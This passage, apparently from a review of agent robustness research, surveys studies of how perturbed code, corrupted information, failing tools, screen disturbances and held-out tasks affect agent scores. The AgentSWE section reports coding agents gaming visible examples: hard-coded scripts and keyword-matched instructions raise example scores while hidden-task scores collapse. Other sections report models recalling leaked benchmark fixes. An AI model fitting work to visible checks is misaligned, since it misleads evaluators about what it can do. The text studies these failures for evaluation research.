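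Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The significance tests rely on approximations, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter method could not establish a drop in any single configuration. The evidence for an overall effect is stronger across the 432 comparisons, one for each combination of task, model and harness. Success fell in 142 of these, rose in 80 and stayed the same in 210. If the rewrites made no difference, rises and falls should have been about equally common.

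The ranking of the models by robustness changed with the harness and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus's drop in mini-SWE agent was the largest in the study, but in OpenCode it lost the least of the four. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and codebase. Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, since the drop could not be distinguished from zero in ten configurations. Even so, a developer who chose Qwen for its robustness in one harness could not have counted on the same result in the other.

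An ordinary leaderboard would have shown almost none of this. In three of the four combinations of benchmark and harness, the rewrites did not change the models' ranking by success rate. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

#### A few tasks with large drops

Opus's 6.7-point average drop on SWE-bench Pro came mostly from a few tasks rather than evenly across all 26. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it, losing an average of roughly 39 points each.

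It is less clear whether those three tasks are unusually fragile. With 20 runs of each version, a single task's success rate must change by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Of the 432 comparisons, 14 met that standard. Chance could produce up to about 22 at the 5% level, though probably fewer, because a task that succeeds on every run cannot show a significant change. No task got worse in all eight combinations of model and harness. With MiniMax in OpenCode, one task from a charting library succeeded 55 points more often after the rewrites. Repeating the experiment on the most affected tasks would show whether the same ones stood out again.

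The records of 20 runs suggest how the rewrites cause trouble. In one, several decoys misled Opus when it searched for a term from the problem description. In another, a test failed near a piece of text that the team had split in two. Kimi blamed the split, decided that its own edit was fine and submitted an incorrect repair. In a third, MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid it. That response is sensible, but it removes the perturbation, so the measured drop may understate the effect of changes that an agent cannot simply undo. Agents did this often enough in early trials that the team limited the number of files containing decoys.

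Even among successful repairs, the cost on SWE-bench Verified rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23%. Agents read more text at each step, and most also took more steps.

#### Larger drops in the search for security flaws

Opus had already solved all 54 tasks, so the test could measure a drop, but its results are weak evidence about harder work. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) covers a harder task, finding security flaws, and reports a much larger effect. After rewriting the code, the researchers checked that an input known to trigger the flaw still triggered it. Rewrites meant to resemble real development reduced the average success rate from 32.8% to 19.1%. Six artificial rewrites, common in earlier research, reduced it only to 26.9%.

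The artificial rewrites did not do more harm, which suggests that agents do not mainly struggle with odd-looking code. Mahmud and colleagues designed a version of their test with only ordinary restructuring but have not run it, so their results cannot confirm the pattern. The two studies' results may also differ because the tasks did. An agent repairing a reported problem has a description to guide it, whereas one looking for a security flaw may have to follow the program's logic through many files. The studies also used different amounts and kinds of rewriting, so comparing them does not show what caused the gap.

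### Whether larger models are more robust

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) claims that model size does not predict robustness, and that larger models are more fragile. The authors tested seven models on 19 science, maths and economics problems. Each problem appeared in its original form and in seven altered versions: a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, a longer version, a shorter version, one set in a classroom, one set in a business, and one that added a contrast with a different scenario. Only the added contrast lowered every model's average score, and the authors say that this change does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

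The study includes three pairs of models, each pair from the same family, which offer the fairest test of the effect of model size. A response counts as stable if its score changes by less than 0.05.

| Family | Smaller model: stable responses | Larger model: stable responses | Smaller model: average change in score | Larger model: average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
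| Hermes 4 (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

Only the Qwen pair supports the claim that larger models are more fragile. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was steadier on both measures, although the paper's text suggests otherwise. The Hermes results are mixed. None of the ten statistically significant differences the paper lists is between models of the same family. Comparisons across families can't isolate the effect of size, because those models also differ in training and design.

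The measurements have further problems. The score measures how closely a model's solution resembles a reference solution, according to a small language model that turns text into numbers. A solution with one wrong digit could therefore score almost as well as a correct one, and a correct solution in an unusual style could score badly. Each version ran only once, with random word choice switched on, so some of the apparent instability is ordinary variation between runs. The limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per response may have cut off models that reason at length. The models used no tools, so the study tests reasoning on written problems rather than agents at work. Its data fit the weaker conclusion that size alone is not a reliable guide, but seven models and 19 problems are too few to establish even that.

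### Whether newer models are less affected

Across the studies, changes that leave a task intact still affect many agents, and neither a high score on the original tasks nor a good robustness result in one setup reliably predicts how large the effect will be. In the studies that compare wording with layout, changes to wording do more harm.

The tracker's figures fit the modest improvement under paraphrase that Rabanser and colleagues found in the newest models they tested, which date from spring 2026. The six most accurate agents have an average paraphrase score of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the other nine, but two of the three least accurate agents scored at least 0.90. The vulnerability study, published in October 2026, includes the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average drop covers all the agents tested and does not show how much that model's score fell.

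Newer agents can still be the better choice even when they lose at least as large a share of their success rate as older agents do. The most accurate agent on the tracker has an 80% success rate on the original wording and keeps about 90% of that after paraphrasing, which leaves it at roughly 72%. Of the other 14 agents, 11 have lower success rates than this even on the original wording.

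## Removing or corrupting information, and making tools fail

Agents in real use often have less to work with than a benchmark gives them. A customer may leave out a booking number, a policy document may be out of date, or a tool may stop working. Tests of these situations make the task harder but are meant to keep it solvable, so the agent has to notice the problem and then ask for what is missing, check what it was given, or find another way to do the task.

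A drop in score on these tests is weaker evidence of brittleness than a drop after a paraphrase. A perfect agent would score the same on both wordings of a request, so any real loss counts against the agent. When a tester deletes a fact or disables a tool, even a perfect agent needs extra steps and may run out of turns. A careful person might also trust a wrong number that looked plausible. The drop therefore reflects both the added difficulty of the task and the agent's failure to cope. Separating the two requires another comparison, such as with people's scores on the altered task or the same agent's score after a warning.

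### Missing, irrelevant and wrong information

Xu and colleagues altered four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool descriptions. They removed information from each source, added irrelevant information, or inserted wrong information, which makes 12 kinds of change. They illustrate these with a programming project.

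| Source | Missing | Irrelevant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No cache lifetime given | An earlier, unrelated request added | Wrong branch of the code named |
| Procedure | Required approval left out | Obsolete workflow kept beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Earlier context | Error report dropped | Discussion of another project added | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
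| Tool descriptions | Required input hidden | Duplicate names for one operation | A name the server doesn't recognise |

These edits are easy to get wrong. If an edit makes the user name the wrong branch, an agent that works on that branch has done what the user asked. In the actual test, the instructions for writing the edits allowed misspelled names but ruled out changing what a name referred to, the value of a number or the correct answer. A second language model then checked that each edit altered only one source and left the task solvable. A simulated user could supply missing information, but only if the agent asked.

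The 25 office tasks described earlier come from the APEX-Agents benchmark. The team also used 25 tasks from Toolathlon, which covers long jobs in ordinary software applications. Each task had one altered version of each kind, so each model made 300 attempts at altered tasks per benchmark, all in the same harness.

In one banking task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings, and the target earns $466 million and costs 4.5 times that, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The testers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, although it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported the purchase price, $2,097 million, instead of the value added.

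Every model scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon counts only complete successes, so only the relative drops can be compared.

| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Relative drop | Toolathlon: original → altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
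| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
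| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score about the same on the original office tasks, with Flash slightly ahead, while Sol leads by more than 33 points on the altered ones. But a small drop alone isn't enough to recommend a model. Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share of its score on the office tasks and Flash lost the largest, yet Flash still scored higher on the altered versions, 47.0 against 39.0.

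The link between general capability and the size of a model's loss is as weak on Toolathlon as on the office tasks. The three most capable models lost less than half as much on average as the other seven, but a model's rank on one benchmark barely predicts its rank on the other.

Among the five models with detailed results, altered procedures and irrelevant additions did the most damage on the office tasks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request stood out as the most harmful change. The simulated user would have supplied the missing detail if asked, so much of that loss probably reflects agents that did not ask.

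### How much 25 tasks can show

Each model attempted each original task once, so one success on Toolathlon is worth four points, and Hunyuan-3-High's score of 16.0 represents four successes. Its relative drop of 48% would have been 31% with three successes and 59% with five. The Toolathlon drops are therefore too imprecise to rank individual models.

The largest difference between models on the office tasks is more reliable. With 25 tasks and scores in the eighties, the standard error of an original score is at most about eight points. Flash fell by 41 points, far more than that, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell by only 4.9. The data are enough to conclude that Flash lost much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust than, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The overall decline is also reliable, since chance alone is unlikely to have lowered all 20 scores.

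Another weakness of the Toolathlon sample is that its 25 tasks may not be typical of the benchmark, which has many more. The team reports only the tasks for which it could finish every version within its computing budget.

### False tool descriptions

Much less data supports the finding that a false tool description does about four times as much harm as a missing tool. It comes from one model, Hunyuan-3-High, on the office tasks. The model's net loss was four successes from 19 rewritten descriptions, one from 19 removed tools, and one from 23 added fake tools. The difference of three successes between rewritten descriptions and removed tools could easily be due to chance.

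The proposed explanation, that a false description causes no error, is still plausible. In one task, the testers either removed a tool for reading text files or falsely described it as able to read only certain file types. An agent without the tool can notice that it is missing and look for another way to open the file, but an agent that believes the false description may skip a file it needs.

False information also made some successful attempts much longer. Hunyuan's successful attempts on altered tasks used 73% more text on average than its successes on the originals, although the median barely changed. The difference comes from a few attempts in which the model kept repeating itself, and false tool descriptions were among the main causes.

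### Whether agents notice the problem

Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated the problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never raised the possibility that its instructions or tools had changed. The most common first error, in 13 attempts, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

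The audit covers only failures, so it can't show whether the agent noticed the problem more often when it succeeded. It also appears to cover only a small part of Flash's losses. Twenty of the 30 failures come from Toolathlon, which is consistent with the fall in Flash's score there. Only ten come from the office tasks, where a fall of 41 points over 300 attempts amounts to 123 lost tasks. Partial credit may explain some of the gap, since an attempt can lose most of its marks without counting as a complete failure.

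### Silent and visible tool failures

A tool can fail visibly, by returning an error, or silently, by returning a wrong answer that looks normal. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of failure in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools and 327 tasks, each of which needs at least five different tool calls. The agent never sees the full list of tools and searches for them by describing, in ordinary language, the information it has or wants.

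Most of the 1,665 tools are obstacles, and only 185 work normally. Another 925 resemble the working tools but are described as outdated or unreliable. The remaining 555 appear to be substitutes used in the blocking test, three for each working tool.

In that test, when the agent searches for a tool it needs, it may receive a substitute instead. For a tool that looks up the status of a refund, one substitute returns an error message, another returns a false value ("tuna" in the paper's example), and a third does a related but different job, such as looking up the status of the order. The test always leaves at least one route to the answer.

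GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no tools blocked. It solved about 30% when only one route to the solution was left, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Part of the drop from 51.9% to 11.36% is due to the longer task rather than the disabled tools, because accuracy also declined as the shortest solution got longer when no tools were blocked.

The comparison between kinds of failure is better controlled, because Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools each time and varied only what the substitutes did. All four models they tested were least accurate after silent failures. Agents used the false value from a silent failure in a later tool call 42.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 55.9% of the time. Agents never used an error message in a later call. They were least likely to call substitutes with the wrong function, because the names and descriptions revealed the mismatch.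 These made up at most 3% of the substitutes that agents called.

When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the testers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than five percentage points. In failed attempts with blocked tools, agents had already found at least one tool that would have moved the task forward before they made 71% of their unproductive calls. In about 81% of its failures with blocked tools, GPT-5.4 gave up and said it could not determine the answer, although its instructions said that every task was solvable.

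### Why agents can look robust to tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues found almost no loss when tools failed openly, which seems to contradict these results. The two tests differ in whether the agent can see the fault and whether trying again works. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A fault is either visible or silent, and affects either the first call to a tool or every call. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Agents attempted each task with and without a prompt warning them about tool failures.

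| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.25% | 71.25% | 68.75% |
| Visible, first call only | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Visible, every call | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, first call only | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent, every call | 6.0% | 25.25% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

When Claude was given a warning, its score barely fell on visible faults that a second call would fix. Those conditions are similar to the Princeton test, which included automatic retries. The score fell by about half when the visible fault was permanent and Claude had to find another tool. So the same model can look very robust or very fragile, depending on the fault tested.

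The results for silent failures are more worrying. Without a warning, both models did no better when only the first call was faulty than when every call was. Repeating a call after a suspicious answer would have made them do much better in the first case, which suggests that they hardly checked at all. The agents recovered much more often after a warning, which shows that some of the failure is a matter of habit. But even with the warning, Claude solved only about a quarter of these tasks.

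A flaw in ToolMaze's harness may have lowered some scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record. The model could then proceed as if the other calls had run. This problem could occur with or without an injected fault, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between visible and silent faults.

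Silent failures are stronger evidence of brittleness when the tool's wrong answer is implausible. A person would notice at once that "tuna" is not a refund status, and probably that a shop can't hold a negative number of items. But if the tool had returned "refund pending" for a refund already paid, a careful clerk might have believed it too.

### Noise from users and tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared problems caused by users with problems caused by tools. The simulated users gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant details, changed the subject or tested the limits of what the agent knew. The tools failed or returned incomplete, false, misleading or excessive information. The researchers added both kinds of noise to τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and to VitaBench, another test with simulated users. They also added tool noise to two sets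 of questions that require searching for facts.

Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Tool noise did more harm than user noise, though how much more depended on the benchmark. Averaged over all the models in the published table, success on τ²-bench fell from about 64% to 42% with tool noise and to 56% with user noise. On VitaBench it fell from about 41% to 32% with tool noise and to 33% with user noise. Among the types of user noise, contradictory instructions did the most damage and vague ones did little. The team suggests that a model can often use general knowledge to repair a badly worded request, but can't reconstruct the contents of a database. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise near the start or end.

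These figures don't estimate how much performance an agent would lose in ordinary use. The team based the kinds of noise on records of real interactions, but tuned the instructions for generating it to lower the score of one model, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The models tested are also dated, with GPT-5.2 among the newest.

AgentNoiseBench found that open failures were the most harmful kind of tool noise, worse than false answers, which conflicts with the results of PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze. The studies generated their faults differently, and an error message alerts the agent to a fault without supplying the missing information, so it helps only if the agent can get that information another way. Permanent visible faults also caused large losses in ToolMaze. The strongest evidence that silent failures are worse comes from tests that hold everything else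 fixed, such as those by Liu and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before acting, are often less robust because they build elaborate explanations around the noise. But in their own τ²-bench results for tool noise, reasoning models lost 31% on average, compared with 38% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without it. If agents seldom encounter such noise in training, an obvious remedy is to add it there, and *Learning to Act under Noise* does this.

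### Pop-ups, resolution changes and other disturbances on screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested such agents with nine common disturbances. They applied each one to all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop jobs, to make 3,321 altered tasks. Five disturbances change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a new screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two others, an accidental click and a minimised window, interfere with its work. The last two are a lost network connection and a demand to log in.

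Even minor disturbances could reduce performance substantially. The team closely examined UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use. It clicked on pop-ups that did not cover the button it needed, and its clicks could miss their targets after the resolution changed. When an accidental click opened a menu, it focused on the menu and abandoned its task. When a window closed unexpectedly, it attributed this to its own previous action. Without a network connection, it kept trying the same kinds of steps.

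These nine disturbances differ greatly as evidence of brittleness, and an average over all of them would hide the differences. A new resolution leaves the task and all the information in place, so a failure there resembles a failure after a paraphrase. A pop-up takes at least one extra click to close, which matters when the agent has only 15 steps. A login screen may require a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent should then stop and report the problem, and a low success rate shows only that the task had become impossible.

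### When the working tool changes during a session

In most of these tests, the fault is part of a single task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examines what happens when a tool stops working after an agent has used it successfully many times. The design comes from a card-sorting test for people in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

The agent handles 90 requests in a row, most of them to find a time for a meeting and draft an email about it. It has 15 tools for finding a time, in three groups of five. The tools all do the same job and differ only in name and description, but only one group works at any moment. Tools in the other two groups report only that they failed. The agent isn't told when the working group changes, although it can see that its calls are failing.

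Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways: group A works again, group C works for the first time, or group B keeps working. The third continuation is a control, because it starts from the same history as the other two. After another 25 requests, the two changed sessions split again in the same way. Each model goes through the whole procedure 16 times.

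A request counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, checks the other information it needs (such as room availability), and takes no forbidden action. The table shows the share of requests completed after the first split.

| Model | Group B goes on working | Group A works again | Group C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
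| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Agents coped much better when they had to return to a familiar tool than when they had to switch to one that had never worked before. Many fell into routines, and every model except GPT-5.5 called tools from the same combination of groups at every request in at least half of the periods after a change. In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on group A at the start and ignored both later changes. When asked for a meeting on Tuesday morning, it tried two tools from group A and noted "All failed." It then took an afternoon time from a tool for comparing time zones and drafted the email. It did much the same for all 25 requests in that period.

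Ye's main measure is stricter than completion. After each change, *s* is the share of the agent's calls for finding a time that go to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares:

Φ = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ

An agent that always calls one tool from each group would complete every request, provided it did the rest of the task properly. But its share would be only one-third, and after two changes Φ would be 1/9, or 0.11. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this, with an average Φ of 0.14 even though most of its requests succeeded. Calling several groups is a reasonable precaution when any of them may fail, though it requires extra calls. An agent can therefore have a low Φ either because it keeps calling a broken tool or because it is taking this precaution, and only the completion rate distinguishes the two cases.

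A clearer error message, stating that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable, barely changed Φ for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although only a few sessions tested this. When Ye reran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5 in a second harness, they behaved broadly as they had in the first.

Two models improved greatly when an added instruction told the agent to keep using the tool that had worked most recently, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's average Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74. Part of this gain comes directly from following the instruction, since avoiding mixed groups raises Φ even if the agent completes no more requests. But DeepSeek also used working tools more often. The share of requests after a switch to a new group in which it used no working tool fell from 36% to zero. MiMo-V2.5 and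 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly changed when given the same instruction.

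## Testing on tasks the developers have not seen

The tests described so far start from an existing task and change it. The results are hard to interpret if the agent has already seen the original task or its answer, because its score could drop after rewording simply because it fails to recall the answer. Evaluators therefore also use held-out tasks, which they keep from the developers and out of the training data. An agent with a real skill should do about as well on these as on public tasks of the same difficulty, and one fitted to the public tasks should do worse.

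### Three ways to fit a test

Exact leakage occurs when the training data contains the test tasks or their answers. An airline agent whose model was trained on the τ-bench answers could make the right booking change without applying the airline's policy.

A model can also be familiar with a type of task without having seen the individual test tasks. For example, it might have practised on thousands of generated airline requests that follow the same policy as the test. That practice is useful if real customers make similar requests, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle hotel bookings. Heavy exposure to one kind of problem can even hurt performance. *Recitation over Reasoning* (a 2025 paper on elementary-school-level problems) found that language models could lose more than half their performance when researchers subtly changed the conditions of familiar problems.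 The paper attributes this drop to the models reciting the solution to the familiar version.

Developers can also fit the harness to public examples without retraining the model. They adjust the instructions and tools, run the examples again and keep whatever raises the score. Some of these changes fix real faults, while others improve results only on those examples.

Testing an agent on new tasks of the same kind can reveal that its score relied on leaked answers or on a harness fitted to particular examples, but not that the agent depends on a familiar task type, because the new tasks are also of that type.

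### CoinRun and the misplaced coin

In 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used separate levels for training and testing in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply of new ones is practically unlimited.

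The team trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level every time, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The team then measured each agent's success over 10,000 attempts at levels from its training set and 10,000 at new ones, and repeated the experiment five times. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the ninth agent did best.

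These new levels could not reveal every shortcut, because the same program generated them and always put the coin at the far right. An agent that had learned to run right would score as well as one that had learned to look for coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the usual levels and tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had always worked in training, just as the Breakout agent's shortcut had worked until the paddle was raised.

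In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random reached it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins because it happened to run into them.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time. But the variety needed differs between games. In a maze where the reward had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

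### High scores on two examples, low scores on six new cases

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between current systems' scores on visible and hidden tests. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents. In each of ten tasks, the coding agent received two example cases and a written requirement, such as translating scientific PDFs. It could submit its work up to ten times and see scores and feedback on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases.

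Five models attempted each task once in OpenAI's Codex harness, for 50 attempts in total. The finished agents all used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in their scores came mainly from the code the coding agents had written.

Eleven of the 50 attempts finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The average across all 50 was 11.2, and 20 attempts scored zero, eight of them by Qwen3.6.

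#### Crashes and fitted solutions

The team examined records of 270 runs of the finished agents on new cases. In 157 of them, the agent failed before its output could be graded. It exited with an error in 139 runs, ran out of time in 15 and failed another basic check in three. Failed runs score zero, so the published averages imply that the other 113 runs averaged about 27 points. These failures explain much of the low overall score, but agents that ran properly also did poorly.

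Fitting a solution too closely to the examples can make it crash on new cases. For a task in database analysis, Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line script that never called the language model. The script searched for phrases from the two examples and ran database queries written for them. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On five of the six new cases it stopped almost immediately with the message "Unknown case type: None", and on the sixth it queried a table that didn't exist. All six were recorded as execution failures, although they happened because the script was written for the two examples.

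The gap between 90 and 9.9 doesn't measure fitting alone, because the new cases are designed to cover requirements that the examples leave out. One PDF example asks for a Chinese translation of a partly scanned document. A new case asks for a Japanese translation of a two-column paper in which a paragraph continues onto the next page. The written requirement covers both, but an agent could fail the new case because it is harder.

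In another part of the study, coding agents made 25 attempts to improve a working agent on an existing benchmark. The examples and the hidden tasks came from the same pool, which makes the comparison cleaner. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the hidden tasks. On PinchBench, a set of office and programming jobs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave the agent instructions for each category that appeared in the examples. This raised the agent's score by 59.4 points on the examples but lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden tasks.

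The team found solutions fitted to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 attempts. The team also kept the version that scored best on only 10 to 50 examples, which probably widened the gap. The best of several versions usually leads partly by luck, which does not carry over to new tasks.

More examples improved scores on new cases only up to a point. On PDF translation, the average score on new cases rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, then stayed about the same, at 33.2, with four. On converting documents into slides, it rose from 4.2 to 33.5 and then fell to 15.2. Each condition had only three attempts, and scores can vary widely between attempts. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts. The exact averages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between scores on the examples and scores on new cases appeared throughout the study.

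### Knowledge of a puzzle format in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Developers can learn what type of task a benchmark uses even when the test tasks themselves are secret. The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles made of grids in which each cell has one of ten values. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that the organisers have not published.

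In their technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, who run the benchmark, argue that models are nevertheless overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because the public and private puzzles are too similar. A reasoning model trained on many public puzzles can learn the kinds of rules that designers tend to use, and then solve private puzzles it has not seen.

The main evidence that models have trained on ARC material comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's organisers gave it the grids as lists of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's published puzzles use those colours for 3 and 6, so the model had almost certainly learned the convention from ARC material in its training data.

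This shows that the model recognised the format, but not how much the recognition helped it. Knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. Some practice on the public puzzles is also intended, since the organisers publish them to teach the format and the basic concepts. They acknowledge that they can't measure the size of the effect or tell whether it was deliberate. A useful test would replace the numbers with unfamiliar symbols, leaving every puzzle's logic intact, and check whether scores fell. Even then, a model could benefit from knowing the usual kinds of rules, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3 changed to interactive games.

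### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is more exposed to exact leakage because its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, and the original fixes are public too. For some time, researchers thought this had little effect. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites several arguments for this view, including the original SWE-bench paper's finding that a task's difficulty was unrelated to its date.

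In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Gemini could give a task's description and the exact code change when told only the task's identification number.

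Such memories are particularly useful when the tests are faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one task, a solution had to use a setting called "edit_only" to pass. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the setting, and added it. A model that had not seen the notes could fix the described problem and still fail the tests.

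These examples prove exposure but don't show how much it raised the average score. *SWE Atlas* (a 2026 benchmark of other coding tasks) compared agents' successful solutions with the original fixes and found too little overlap for the agents to have copied them word for word. But an agent could still have remembered which file to change and then written its own code.

#### Disguising familiar projects

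In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agents depend on familiar projects. They reworded the bug reports, reordered the code, rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior, and renamed files and functions. For example, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". Software changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, as in the Princeton test of renamed tool inputs. Every agent used the same simple harness.

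| Model and tasks | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The Gemini sample is not typical, because the team chose the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.0. Reordering or rewriting the code lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4 points, similar to the small average drops that Mahmud and colleagues found with their rewrites.

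Most of the agents' extra work went into finding the right code. In one task from Django, a web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

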